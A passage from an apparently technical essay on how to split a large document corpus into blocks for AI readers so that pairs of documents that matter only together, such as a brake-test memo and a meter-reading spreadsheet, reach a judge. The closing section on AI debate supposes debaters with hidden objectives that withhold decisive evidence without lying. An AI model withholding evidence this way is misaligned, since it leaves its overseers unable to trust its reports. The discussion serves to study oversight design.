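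Earlier work had shown that no such guarantee is possible if the blocks can be filled in any way. The guaranteed share is then at most a constant times (log *k*)/√*k*, which falls towards zero as *k* grows. Semantic clustering may do much better than this worst case, but its blocks are not random, so the theorem does not cover it.

The proof considers the items of the best possible set that some reader left out. A reader leaves out an item when other items in the block add at least as much. Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam split the value lost in this way into two parts:

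- The value that the omitted items would still have added to their readers' selections. This is at most the value of the best reader's selection, because there are at most *k* such items and each would add no more than the average item that its reader chose.
- The value that the readers' selections had already made redundant. With random blocks, this is on average at most the value of an average reader's selection, because each item is equally likely to be in any block and so cannot be placed systematically with the items that overlap it.

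The best possible set is therefore worth at most the combined value of its surviving part, the best reader's selection, and an average reader's selection. At least one of these three must be worth at least a third as much as the best possible set.

An experiment with current language models shows how the choice of blocks affects this kind of selection. Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues (2026), in *Deal With It*, split the top 100 search results for a query into five blocks of 20. A model ranked each block and passed on its best four passages, and a final call ranked those 20. When the blocks followed the search order, the first block held the search engine's highest-rated passages, and often more than four of them were worth passing on. If the ten best passages are equally likely to be anywhere in the top 30 results, such blocks lose 2.9 of them on average, while dealing the results out to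 the blocks in turn, like cards, loses 0.05. Random blocks lose 0.15 on average, wherever the ten best passages are.

With Gemini 3 Flash on ten sets of queries, the final rankings scored 54.9 out of 100 for blocks in search order, 57.4 for random blocks and 57.6 for dealt ones. The difference between random and dealt blocks was within the margin of error. Semantic clusters could have the same problem as blocks in search order. If most of the important items are on one topic and every reader's report has the same length, the reader of that topic has to leave some out. The procedure took six model calls, whereas Clavié and colleagues calculate that putting every pair of passages together in at least one call would take at least 30. It could skip most pairs because a relevant passage usually looks relevant by itself.

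The memo and the spreadsheet violate the assumption of diminishing returns. If *f* is the improvement in the judge's average score, each document alone adds 0 and the two together add 0.062. The spreadsheet therefore adds 0.062 to a set that contains only the memo, but nothing to an empty set.

This makes one step of the proof false. The step assumes that removing an item from the best set lowers its value by no more than the item added when the set was built one item at a time. If the memo came first, it added 0 and the spreadsheet then added 0.062. Suppose one reader forwards the spreadsheet but another leaves out the memo. According to the proof, the loss is at most 0, but the actual loss is 0.062, because the spreadsheet is worthless without the memo.

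No other proof could restore the guarantee for such pairs. In 98% of random assignments, the two documents are in different blocks, and both would reach the judge only by luck. Even a reader who recognised every decisive pair within a block would select this one in only 2% of assignments, and that share falls as the corpus grows. The step-by-step method could miss the pair even when one reader has both documents, because it adds one item at a time and neither document looks useful at the first step.

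## Noticing a combination in a block, and rejoining one that was split

A reader who has both the brake-test memo and the spreadsheet of meter readings may still fail to connect them. Conversely, two readers who have one document each may report enough for the judge to make the connection. The chance of exposing the falsified records in one round is

*P* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*r*

where *p* is the chance that the two documents share a block, *d* is the chance that a reader who has both notices the conflict, and *r* is the chance that someone notices it when merging the reports on two separate blocks. The rule for filling the blocks determines *p*. It may also affect *d*, because it determines what else the reader has to read. The form of the reports has a large effect on *r*.

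### Why pairs are hard to find in a long text

*No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) classifies tasks by how quickly the work grows with the size of the corpus. It measures work as the number of questions someone would have to ask an imagined oracle that can answer questions about only a few documents at a time. Finding out when a company was founded takes one question per document, so 100 questions for 100 documents. Finding every contradiction among them takes one question per pair, or 4,950 questions. The paper calls this rate of growth corpus task complexity, which is linear for the first task and quadratic for the second.

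The CTC-BENCH test suite has 12 linear tasks and 10 harder ones, seven of which involve comparing all pairs. Finding the two supporting passages for a HotpotQA question counts as linear, because the question leads to one passage and that passage leads to the other. Good results on such questions are therefore weak evidence that a model would notice an unexpected conflict.

In the contradiction task, each document is one sentence based on medical research, and three pairs of these sentences are contradictory. In one pair, the first sentence states that smoking protects against a form of kidney cancer, and the second states that it raises the risk. The shortest texts, of about 2,000 tokens, typically contain 56 sentences, which form 1,540 possible pairs. The longest, of about 32,000 tokens, contain 762 sentences, which form about 290,000 possible pairs.

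Singhal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately for each task on texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. Its average score on the linear tasks fell from 0.910 with the shortest texts to 0.788 with the longest, and its average on the harder tasks fell from 0.851 to 0.511. They also tested it on ten of the tasks with texts of 128,000 tokens, four times the longest training length. There it kept between 28% and 100% of its 32,000-token score on the linear tasks, but only 4% to 14% on the harder ones.

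The memo and the spreadsheet would probably be harder to match than these sentences. The contradictory sentences share a subject, while the rest of the text comes from unrelated abstracts, so each pair stands out. A language model also wrote one sentence of each pair, and Singhal and colleagues warn that traces of its style probably make the task easier than a realistic search. They also matched four linear tasks with versions that apply the same comparison to every pair. The gap between the two versions widened as the texts grew, and fastest where the comparison was hardest.

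Larger models should do better than one with four billion parameters, but even GPT-5 failed almost completely at comparing pairs of entries in the tests by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab. Neither experiment included a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show how large a block the best current models can search reliably.

A model that reasons in writing can also work through the pairs one by one. If each comparison takes ten tokens, a block of 49 items needs about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, which is feasible. A block of 800 items needs about 3.2 million.

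### Block size and detection

Larger blocks raise *p* but lower *d*. With random assignment, *p* is almost proportional to the number of items in a block, and a round requires the same amount of reading whatever the block size. Enlarging the blocks therefore helps as long as *d* falls more slowly than *p* rises.

Treating the CTC-BENCH scores as estimates of *d* gives a rough idea of when larger blocks stop helping. Going from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens makes *p*, the chance that two documents share a block, about 16 times as large, while the average score on the harder tasks falls by only 40%. So *pd* rises almost tenfold. Going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens makes *p* four times as large but cuts the score to at most 14% of its former value, so *pd* falls by at least 44%. The best blocks for this model would therefore be tens of thousands of tokens long. A model trained on longer texts could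 probably use larger ones.

A complete set of designed rounds, called a pass, guarantees that every pair of items shares a block, so the chance of finding a given pair in one pass depends only on *d*. The table uses the example corpus of 2,401 items and invented values of *d*. The last two columns show what is needed for at least a 90% chance of finding the pair.

| Items per block | Assumed *d* | Rounds per pass | Passes needed | Tokens read |
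|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.9 | 50 | 1 | 120 million |
| 343 | 0.6 | 8 | 3 | 58 million |
| about 800 | 0.3 | 4 | 7 | 67 million |

With these values, the middle block size requires the least reading. Three passes, each with a detection rate of 0.6, find the pair with a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and require half as much reading as the small blocks.

This assumes that a miss in one pass does not make a miss in the next more likely. That is reasonable if the reader overlooked a line in a long block and the next pass puts the document in a different place. But a reader who never considers that a test bench needs electricity will miss the conflict in every pass and at every block size.

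It is also unclear whether the number of pairs or the length of the text does more harm. A block of 49 items from the example corpus contains 1,176 pairs, fewer than the shortest texts in the contradiction task contain. But at 49,000 tokens, it is longer than any text Singhal and colleagues trained their model on.

Readers should report even weak suspicions, because false alarms take few tokens to check. A complete pass examines 2,881,200 pairs, so readers who wrongly flag one pair in 10,000 would produce about 288 false alarms for one real conflict. Giving each flagged pair to a fresh reader takes about 2,000 tokens per pair. The total is about 578,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the tokens used in one round.

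### Similar or unrelated company

The other items in a block might also affect whether a reader notices a pair. Several experiments have compared similar and mixed groups, but on other tasks.

Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, saved money by putting several questions in one prompt. In tests with OpenAI's Codex, they grouped questions on common sense, arithmetic and whether one sentence follows from another. They filled the batches at random, with similar questions, or with deliberately varied ones. Overall, neither the similar nor the varied batches did better than the random ones. They suspect that a wrong answer to an early question can mislead the model on later ones. Accuracy usually fell as the batches grew. In a separate test on questions about tables, it fell most when the prompt included the most text from each table.

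Fan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-Effective In-Context Learning for Entity Resolution*, had GPT-3.5 decide whether two database records described the same thing, such as a product or a song. Each prompt contained eight pairs of records, and the model judged each pair separately. The model did worst when the pairs in a prompt were similar to each other. According to Fan and colleagues, this was because it had trouble telling similar pairs apart and tended to give them all the same answer.

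Varied batches did best overall, but whether they beat random batches depended on which solved examples were in the prompt. When Fan and colleagues chose examples to suit the questions in each batch, varied batches averaged 87.9 out of 100 and random batches averaged 84.4. When every prompt had the same eight examples, random batches scored slightly higher.

In *BatchEval* (2024), Yuan, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate conversational replies in batches of ten. They redrew the batches in each of five rounds and averaged the ratings. Some batches contained replies with similar earlier ratings, some had a wide range of ratings, and others were random. Similarity here means similar quality, not similar content. The averaged ratings agreed with human ones best when the batches were varied and worst when they were similar. In batches of similar quality, the ratings tended to be too high or too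 low as a group, presumably because GPT-4 had nothing better or worse to compare the replies with.

| Task | Similar | Random | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (average accuracy on five datasets) | 74.0 | 75.4 | 73.9 |
| Matching records, same examples in every prompt (average of eight datasets) | 82.4 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| Matching records, examples chosen for each batch (average of eight datasets) | 83.3 | 84.4 | 87.9 |
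| Rating replies (correlation with human ratings) | 0.671 | 0.731 | 0.752 |

Yuan and colleagues also explain why it helps to redraw the batches. If *y* is the correct rating and *s̄* is the average of several ratings *s*, then

(*s̄* − *y*)² = average of (*s* − *y*)² − variance of *s*

Suppose the correct rating is 3. Two ratings of 4 average to 4, which is off by one point. Ratings of 2 and 4 are also each off by one point, but they average to 3. Grouping a document with different documents in each round makes the errors in its ratings more varied, so they cancel out more. Repeated random rounds could therefore improve readers' judgements of single documents, as well as bringing new pairs together.

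Grouping by similarity did better than grouping at random in *AgentGrad* (2026), where Chu, Seo and colleagues studied systems of several language models, each with its own instructions. When a system failed at a task, a model wrote a note on how to change the instructions. Chu and colleagues grouped these notes at random or by similarity, then revised the instructions using either a group's combined notes or one general lesson drawn from them. The table gives scores for the revised systems, which all used GPT-5 mini, on HotpotQA and on PUPA, which tests whether a system can use an outside model without revealing private information.

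| Groups | What the revision used | HotpotQA | PUPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All notes | 70.9 | 92.2 |
| Random | General lesson | 71.6 | 94.8 |
| Similar | All notes | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Similar | General lesson | 73.9 | 95.2 |

Grouping by similarity added about two points on HotpotQA and less than half a point on PUPA. Each method had only three runs, with standard errors between 0.5 and 1.6 points, so the HotpotQA gain is suggestive and the PUPA gain could easily be chance. Grouping the notes by their embeddings gave nearly the same results as asking a language model to group them.

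These findings are compatible because the tasks are different. Drawing a general lesson from several notes requires seeing what they have in common, whereas rating replies or matching records requires telling them apart. Looking for a flawed assumption shared by ten alignment papers is more like the first task, so putting similar papers in the same block would probably help.

None of the four experiments tests whether a reader notices items that decide a question only in combination. The models could answer each question, match each pair of records and rate each reply on its own, and each note described a separate failure. Either kind of block could make it easier to connect the memo and the spreadsheet. In a random block, few other documents will mention the first week of March, so the shared date may stand out. In a block about brake testing, dozens of documents may mention that week, but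 one of them could be a manual that helps the reader link the two by stating that the test bench runs on mains electricity.

### How splitting a text loses information

If the two documents are in different blocks, everything depends on the reports. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, analyse systems in which worker models read consecutive chunks of a text and a manager model merges their reports. They write the share of a perfect score that such a system achieves as a product of three factors:

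ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

- ρ_task is the share that the best possible manager could achieve with the best possible reports in the required format. It is low if the format has no room for a detail that matters.
- ρ_agg compares the actual manager with the best possible one when both have those ideal reports.
- ρ_model compares the actual manager's score with the workers' real reports to its score with the ideal ones.

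If the factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, the system achieves 54% of a perfect score. Taking −ln of each factor turns the product into a sum of three losses.

Xu and colleagues could not measure the factors directly, so they inferred which loss was largest from how scores changed with chunk size. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 70B on texts of 128,000 tokens, scored out of 1. In the last task, the model must work out which character's name is missing from a script.

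| Task | Whole text | 1,000-token chunks | 16,000-token chunks | 64,000-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Find the *k*th largest or smallest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Answer questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Summarise a book | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Identify a character | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

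Splitting helped with the first four tasks because the model handled long texts badly. On the number task, Llama with 16,000-token chunks did better than GPT-4o, a stronger model, which scored 0.33 when it read the whole text. Both models date from 2024, and the performance of newer ones would probably drop less on a long text.

The clues to the character's identity, however, are spread through the conversations, and small chunks separated them. Xu and colleagues call this the silo effect, and better workers cannot overcome it if their reports leave out what the manager needs. Making neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens did not help on this task. It would not help with the memo and the spreadsheet either, since they could be anywhere in the corpus.

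Xu and colleagues also prove that a system of weaker models eventually beats a stronger model reading everything at once, if the stronger model's loss grows faster than linearly with input length. But the proof assumes that splitting and merging add at most a fixed amount of loss per chunk. A single pair of documents can violate this assumption, because missing the connection between them can make the whole answer wrong.

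Sometimes better instructions for the workers prevent the loss. Suppose the question is which number is the second smallest, and the chunks are (3, 8, 9) and (5, 6, 7). The answer is 5. If each worker reports only its second smallest number, the manager receives 8 and 6 and cannot recover the answer. If each worker reports its two smallest numbers, the manager receives 3, 8, 5 and 6, which is enough to find it. Xu and colleagues had a planning model write such instructions, which improved the results. They treat the improvement as better merging, although a report with room for only one number seems to be a task loss by their own definition.

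The planner could do this because it could tell from the question exactly what each worker had to keep. But a planner asked whether a company falsified its test records could not tell from that question that someone should keep a column of zeros.

Singhal and colleagues provide further evidence that a model does worse at finding pairs when it reads documents separately. They tested block-sparse attention, which takes less compute because the words of each document can draw only on that document, while the final question and answer can draw on everything. This made almost no difference on the linear tasks. On the harder tasks, it lowered the score by 27% with 2,000 tokens and 66% with 32,000, even though they applied it to only a quarter of the model's layers and the others still carried information forward from earlier documents.

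The model's average score on the contradiction task with block-sparse attention rose by 0.773 when part of its training used full attention, which let it practice on complete comparisons. The score must have been below 0.23 before. A reader can apparently learn what to retain from a document for later comparison. But the model had 20,000 practice examples of one kind of contradiction, and an investigator rarely has anything comparable.

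### The memo and the spreadsheet in summaries

Suppose both documents also name the brake project, Kestrel, which makes merging easier than in the original example. Each reader has 49 items and writes a 1,000-token report, which leaves about 20 tokens per item. The details the readers keep determine whether the judge can see the conflict.

| Report on the memo | Report on the spreadsheet | What the judge can infer |
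|---|---|---|
| All Kestrel brake parts tested, 1–7 March | Kestrel test bench drew no power, 1–7 March | The documents conflict |
| All Kestrel brake parts tested in March | Kestrel test bench drew no power, 1–7 March | The tests may have taken place later in March |
| All brake parts tested, 1–7 March | A test bench drew no power, 1–7 March | The company may have used another bench |
| All Kestrel brake parts tested, 1–7 March | Electricity use was normal this quarter | Nothing seems wrong |

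In the second and third cases, a careful judge could ask to see the original documents. In the fourth, the judge has no reason to ask, because the report on the spreadsheet is accurate and a summary of a quarter's electricity use could reasonably leave out one idle week.

The judge can see the conflict outright only if both reports keep the date and the project name. If each of these four details survives with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, all four survive 66% of the time. If intermediate readers first merge the reports in groups, and the two reports go to different groups, each detail has to survive twice, and the chance falls to 43%. With a probability of 0.5 per detail and only one level of reports, the chance is 6%.

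Even 6% is more than the 2% chance that the two documents share a block in one random round. With *p* = 0.02, *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.06, the chance of exposing the falsification is about 0.018 + 0.06, or 8%, and most of it comes from merging. But the real value of *r* could be much lower, because a reader who sees nothing unusual in the spreadsheet may not mention it. It could also be higher if readers know which details to keep.

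### Structured notes and follow-up questions

One way to preserve such details is to have readers fill in a form instead of writing a free summary. *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a structured format for the information that models pass on from each chunk of a long document. Splitting a document can separate a chunk from information needed to understand it, and the structured format is meant to help with this. Splitting can also lead to conflicting answers from different chunks, which the system resolves by calibrating the model's confidence in each answer. Zhou and colleagues report that the system outperformed representative open and commercial models built for long texts.

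Resolving conflicts could be harmful in the brake case, because both reports are accurate and the conflict between them is the evidence of falsification. A merger should prefer the more reliable report when one reader has made a mistake. In this case, a merger that accepted the memo because it is more explicit, and discarded the meter readings, would remove the evidence the judge needs. The merging instructions should therefore require the merger to pass on conflicts along with their sources.

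For the brake case, a form could ask which dates an item discusses, which people, projects and equipment it names, and what it states or implies about them. At 30 tokens per item, notes on the whole example corpus would total about 72,000 tokens, which one model can easily read at once. Software could also sort the notes by date, which would put those on the memo and the spreadsheet close together.

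A merger who reads all the notes at once has, in effect, a single block of 2,401 very short items. That block contains about 2.9 million pairs, roughly ten times as many as the longest texts on which Singhal and colleagues trained their model. Sorting the notes by a field makes the search easier if that field links the two documents, but not if the form has no field for the link, or if the reader recorded only that the spreadsheet contains meter readings.

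The judge can also send questions back to the readers. Suppose the first reports list 60 statements by the company that it had tested something. The judge could give this list to every reader and ask whether anything in their block suggests that one of those tests did not take place. This takes one more round of reading and compares the 60 statements with 2,401 items, which makes about 144,000 pairs instead of 2.9 million. It also makes the search more like a linear task in CTC-BENCH, finding the sentence that contradicts a given claim.

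This would probably take the least work to find the spreadsheet, because the memo's statement that tests took place is obviously relevant to whether the company falsified its test records. The reader still has to realise that an idle bench contradicts the memo, but now has a specific reason to look for a contradiction. If neither document had seemed relevant by itself, the judge's list would have included neither, and the follow-up question would not have led to the pair.

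## Schemes that mix semantic and random blocks

Semantic clustering and random assignment miss different pairs, so a reading plan can use both. The figures for the example corpus of 2,401 items in blocks of 49 are calculated, and they cover only whether one reader receives both documents of a pair, such as the brake-test memo and the spreadsheet of meter readings.

### One semantic round, then random rounds

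The simplest mixed scheme reads the corpus once in semantic blocks and reshuffles it for every later round. Suppose clustering puts 40% of the decisive pairs in the same block. Each random round has a 2% chance of bringing together any pair that clustering separated, so after one semantic round and nine random ones the chance for a decisive pair is

0.40 + 0.60 × (1 − 0.98⁹) ≈ 0.50

Ten random rounds would give 18%, and ten repeats of the same clustering would give 40%. All three plans cost 24 million tokens.

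Replacing one of ten random rounds with a semantic one carries little risk. Even if clustering separates the memo from the spreadsheet, their chance of sharing a block at least once falls only from 18% to 17%.

Each random round after the semantic round adds at most 1.2 percentage points. Reaching 90% would take another 89 rounds, compared with 114 for random assignment alone.

For combinations of three items, the semantic round matters much more. Random assignment needs 26 rounds to match clustering that brings together 1% of the decisive triples, and about 1,300 rounds to match clustering that brings together 40%. The three documents about a family's holidays would probably be in the same semantic block, but almost certainly not in the same random one.

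Later readers also need to know what earlier readers have found. *ReadingMachine* has a procedure for this within single documents. After extracting claims from each passage, the model reads the whole document along with those claims and adds only claims that depend on several parts of the text. Readers in the random rounds could get similar instructions, so that they report mainly what they learn from the new combinations.

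### Clusters as the first of 50 designed rounds

Designed rounds arrange the example corpus in a square of 49 rows and 49 columns, and one of the 50 rounds uses the columns as blocks. If each column holds one cluster, that round is a semantic round. The other 49 rounds then bring together every pair from different clusters exactly once.

This requires clusters of exactly 49 items, so some items have to move from a full cluster to one with space. The size limit does less harm than it would in a single semantic round, because any similar items it separates will be grouped together later.

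The complete plan still costs 120 million tokens. Clustering adds no reading and simply moves the similar pairs to the front of the queue. If the budget covers only ten rounds, the chance for a decisive pair is

0.40 + 0.60 × 9/49 ≈ 0.51

This assumes that someone shuffles the items within each column and picks the nine later rounds at random. The advantage over random rounds is only one percentage point at this stage, but it grows. After 50 rounds, the designed plan has covered every pair, while one semantic round and 49 random ones would bring together 78% of the decisive pairs.

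Like any set of designed rounds, the plan does almost nothing for a triple whose items belong to three different clusters.

### Blocks with one item from each cluster

Each block in the later designed rounds contains one item from every cluster. One can also build such blocks without a full design by drawing one item at random from each cluster for each block until the clusters are empty. Fan and colleagues formed their varied batches in roughly this way, and once some clusters had run out, they took questions from the remaining ones in turn.

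Spreading the clusters across blocks hardly changes the chance that distant items meet. Wherever the memo is placed, the spreadsheet is equally likely to be in any of the 49 blocks, so the chance that they meet is 1/49, or 0.0204, compared with 0.02 in an ordinary random round. Over nine rounds, spreading raises their chance of meeting by about 0.3 percentage points, but it prevents two items from the same cluster from ever meeting.

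The gain is small because random blocks are already varied. A random block of 49 contains items from about 31 of the 49 clusters, and only about 24 of its 1,176 pairs come from the same cluster. Excluding those pairs makes room for only 2% more pairs from different clusters.

Variety might still help the reader. It did in one of the record-matching tests by Fan and colleagues, though those tests did not involve unexpected conflicts. Raising the chance of noticing a conflict from 0.60 to 0.62 would be worth more than the extra meetings.

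### Random hashing by similarity

A single method can also favour similar pairs while leaving unrelated ones a chance. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, described the method now called SimHash. It treats each embedding as an arrow from a common origin and draws a random plane through that origin. Each item gets a 1 or a 0 depending on which side of the plane its arrow lies. If the angle between two arrows is θ, in radians, the chance that they get the same bit is

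1 − θ/π

Two arrows at right angles have a one-half chance of falling on the same side of a random plane. With *k* independent planes, the chance that all the bits agree for two arrows separated by an angle θ is (1 − θ/π)^*k*. Six planes give 64 possible blocks, which would hold 37.5 items on average. Drawing new planes for every round moves the boundaries, so a pair separated in one round can share a block in the next.

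| Cosine similarity | Chance of meeting in one round | Chance in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 0 | 1.6% | 15% |
| −0.1 | 1.1% | 10% |

Unrelated items, with a similarity of 0, share a block as often as they would if assigned to 64 blocks at random. The memo and the spreadsheet had a similarity of 0.1 in the simplified model of embeddings, which raises their chance of sharing a block at least once in ten rounds from 15% to 20%. Two memos about brake parts, with a similarity of 0.9, would share a block in about four of the ten rounds. Those repeats take up reading time, but they give several readers a chance to notice what the memos imply together.

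SimHash does not guarantee every pair of items a minimum chance of meeting. Items with negative similarity meet less often than under random assignment, and a company that could make two documents dissimilar enough could make them very unlikely to meet. A plan based on SimHash therefore still needs some purely random rounds.

The blocks also vary in size. *Discovering Data Structures* (2024), which used SimHash as a baseline for a learned search method, gave every combination of bits the same number of places and moved any overflow to a random empty place. The same rule would keep blocks small enough to read, but it would separate some similar items.

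### Why the embeddings need centring first

The table assumes that unrelated items have embeddings at right angles, but raw embeddings often lie in a narrow cone. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, found that every embedding from a given model contains nearly the same mean vector. In five models whose embeddings have length 1, its length ranged from 0.19 to 0.85. The average similarity of two randomly chosen texts is the square of that length, so it ranged from about 0.04 to 0.72.

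Similarity can be higher still within one field. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) reports a median similarity of 0.833 between arbitrary papers on transportation research. At that similarity, two items have a 29% chance of agreeing on all six bits. A typical item in the example corpus would then share a block with about 700 others, too many for any reader to examine carefully. Splitting the block at random would undo most of the grouping that the hashing had achieved.

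The remedy is to centre the embeddings by subtracting their average from each one before drawing the planes. In *Beyond coauthorship*, subtracting the mean, removing the strongest remaining direction and rescaling lowered the median similarity to −0.010.

Herman (2026), in *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins*, calculated how much the shared mean distorts SimHash. If *m* is the average similarity and θ is the angle between two items without the shared mean, SimHash works with a smaller angle θ′, where

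sin(θ′/2) = √(1 − *m*) × sin(θ/2)

With *m* = 0.91, the value for one model Herman tested, a right angle shrinks to about 25 degrees. In a search system built on SimHash, centring that model's embeddings raised the share of the true closest matches among the candidates from 0.136 to 0.468. Centring lowered the share by 0.12 and 0.16 in two tests with ColBERTv2, whose embeddings have a much weaker common direction. Anyone setting up the blocks should therefore measure the mean before deciding whether to subtract it.

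Ren and colleagues also tried whitening, a stronger correction that rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, but it lowered the average test score of all five models. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) found that similarity depended on text length even after centring, so short memos could still be separated from long reports.

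### Overlapping clusters and reserved places

A cluster boundary can separate the two items in a pair. Letting an item join more than one cluster, as in RAPTOR, can bring them together. If every item joins its two nearest clusters, the amount of reading doubles, and most of the new pairs still contain items that are fairly similar to each other. The clusters in the MuSiQue experiment already overlapped, yet they separated most of the supporting pairs.

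Another option is to reserve places in each semantic block for random documents from other clusters. If each block has 44 cluster members and five random documents, the corpus needs 55 blocks and about 11% more reading than one ordinary round. If the memo and the spreadsheet belong to different clusters, they have a 0.45% chance of sharing a block. Using the same extra reading for a partial random round would give them about a 0.2% chance, so reserving places looks more efficient.

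However, the guests displace similar items. An item in a cluster of 44 has about 10% fewer partners than one in a cluster of 49, which could lower the share of decisive pairs that clustering brings together from 40% to about 36%. The loss should be smaller if the displaced items are the least similar ones, but it would probably still exceed the gain. Separate random rounds are a better way to reach distant pairs.

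*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), a paper on training language models, argues that a few examples from another cluster can improve a training batch, while too many make it worse. The few examples help by correcting a bias in an average over the batch. A reader who notices that a memo contradicts a spreadsheet isn't averaging anything, so the argument gives little reason to expect that adding a few documents from other clusters would help a reader.

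Reserved places are much more useful for items that someone already considers important. If the memo has a place in every block, the other 2,400 items fill 50 blocks of 48, and the memo is read alongside all of them for 2% more reading than one round. Reserving places for five such items would take 11% more, the same extra reading as the random guests. The investigator has to choose the five. A memo that states when the company ran its tests is a plausible choice and a spreadsheet of electricity readings is not, but choosing either one is enough to bring the two together.

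### Pairing every memo with every spreadsheet

An investigator who doesn't know which documents conflict may still have a good idea of their types. For example, written statements about what happened often conflict with automatic records of it. Suppose the corpus contains 245 memos and 490 spreadsheets. If the memos are divided into 11 groups of at most 24 and the spreadsheets into 20 groups of at most 25, one block for each pairing of a memo group with a spreadsheet group makes 11 × 20 = 220 blocks. About 4.5 ordinary rounds would have the same number of blocks, but because some groups are not full, the reading comes to 10.3 million tokens, or about 4.3 rounds.

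Every memo then shares a block with every spreadsheet. In 4.3 random rounds, a given memo and spreadsheet would have only an 8% chance of sharing a block. Spreading both types evenly over the blocks of ordinary rounds would not achieve this, because each memo would still have only a 1/49 chance per round of sharing a block with a given spreadsheet. The scheme is more efficient because it leaves out the other 1,666 items. About half the pairs in these blocks consist of a memo and a spreadsheet, compared with only about 4% in a random block.

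Afrati and colleagues call this task with two lists the X-to-Y problem. Their theorem gives a minimum number of blocks,

2 × *X* × *Y* / *s*²

where *X* and *Y* are the total sizes of the lists and *s* is the capacity of a block. For the memos and spreadsheets this is 2 × 245 × 490 / 49², or 100.

The true minimum is at least twice as high. The theorem allows each memo up to 49 places for spreadsheets in its block, and each spreadsheet up to 49 places for memos, but the two types share the same 49 places. A block therefore contains at most 24 × 25 = 600 useful pairs. Covering all 120,050 pairs takes at least 201 blocks, so the simple plan, with 220, is close to the minimum. Using groups of at most 23 memos and 26 spreadsheets reduces the number of blocks to 209.

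Real documents differ in length, which makes the arrangement harder. Afrati and colleagues prove that finding the best plan for items of different sizes is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their practical method packs each list into bins, then makes a block from every pair of bins, one from each list. If the longest memo is 30,000 tokens and a block holds 49,000, the memo bins hold 30,000 tokens and the spreadsheet bins hold 19,000. A spreadsheet longer than 19,000 tokens would not fit in a block with the longest memo, so someone would have to shorten or split one of them.

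Pairing by type complements clustering, because clustering tends to separate prose from tables. But this plan covers only about one in 24 pairs in the corpus. It would not bring together two memos that contradict each other, or the bank record and the company register that connect the brake manufacturer to the safety inspector.

### Links through shared names, dates and accounts

The bank record and the company register name the same consultancy, so a search for shared names would connect them. *ConRAG* (2026) uses such links to find documents for questions that require several steps. Its software collects single words and capitalised phrases, and discards any that occur in only one document, since these cannot link two documents. A language model then classifies the rest as names or not, and processes overlapping phrases such as "united" and "united states" together.

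The amount of reading depends on how common a name is. Reading the only two documents that mention a consultancy takes about 2,000 tokens. A name in 49 documents fills a block, and the brake company's name might link almost the whole corpus. A practical rule would be to use rare names first and ignore any name that occurs in more documents than fit in a block.

A list limited to names would miss the link between the memo and the spreadsheet, which have only a week in March in common. The software would also have to recognise dates and account numbers, and convert "the first week of March" and a column of daily timestamps to the same form.

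Combining several kinds of link covers more pairs but takes more reading. Titiya and colleagues chose to link texts and tables that were highly similar on any one measure, which gave each piece about 30 neighbours on average. Requiring high similarity on every measure gave each piece fewer than three, which left the collection too fragmented for their purposes. In the example corpus, reading every item with its neighbours would take about 31 rounds if each item had 30 neighbours and 3.7 rounds if each had 2.7, compared with the 50 rounds that cover every pair.

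Some decisive pairs have no direct link. The memo that cancels a contract and the table of later payments connect only through a third document, such as a register that gives both the supplier's name and its account number. Software would have to follow two links to bring the memo and the table together. With 30 neighbours per item, following two links could reach as many as 900 items.

Many systems also discard pairs below a fixed similarity before any reader sees them. *Privacy Washing* (2026) looked for contradictions between commitments and practices in companies' privacy policies, and sent only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5 to its panel of judges. The judges confirmed 32 contradictions, 13 of which had a similarity between 0.50 and 0.55. Finding that many just above the limit suggests that there were more just below it.

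*BioDivergence* (2026), which looks for conflicting claims in biomedical abstracts, scores candidate pairs on similarity, shared entities and signs of disagreement, but drops every pair whose similarity is below 0.40. That rule would drop the memo and the spreadsheet, whose similarity is 0.1, whatever other evidence connected them. Shared dates or names should be able to qualify a pair however low its similarity.

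### Requests from debaters

If two AI debaters have searched the corpus before arguing their cases, they may know which documents belong together. The judge could let each of them name items for a fresh reader to examine side by side. A request for two items uses about 2,000 tokens, so 1,000 requests use fewer tokens than one round. No other method comes close to using so few tokens to examine a pair that somebody has already found. The reader sees the original documents, so the judge does not have to accept the debater's description of them. Each debater would need a separate allowance so that neither could use up the other's budget with pointless requests.

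A debater still has to find the pair first, which means searching the same 2.9 million combinations as everyone else. The debater's instructions may also lead away from the pair. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters were instructed to prioritize sources that strongly supported their side. A debater who followed that advice one document at a time would pass over both the memo and the spreadsheet, because neither supports either side alone.

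A debater must also have a reason to show the reader the pair. In the brake case, the debater who accuses the company would gain from showing it, so the opponent's silence would not matter. But that protection fails if neither debater benefits from the disclosure, or if both are copies of a model whose objectives favor hiding something. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters who remain honest and follow the rules can still pursue hidden objectives. The paper focuses on the risk that they might disclose information they should not, but a debater could also withhold a request without lying.

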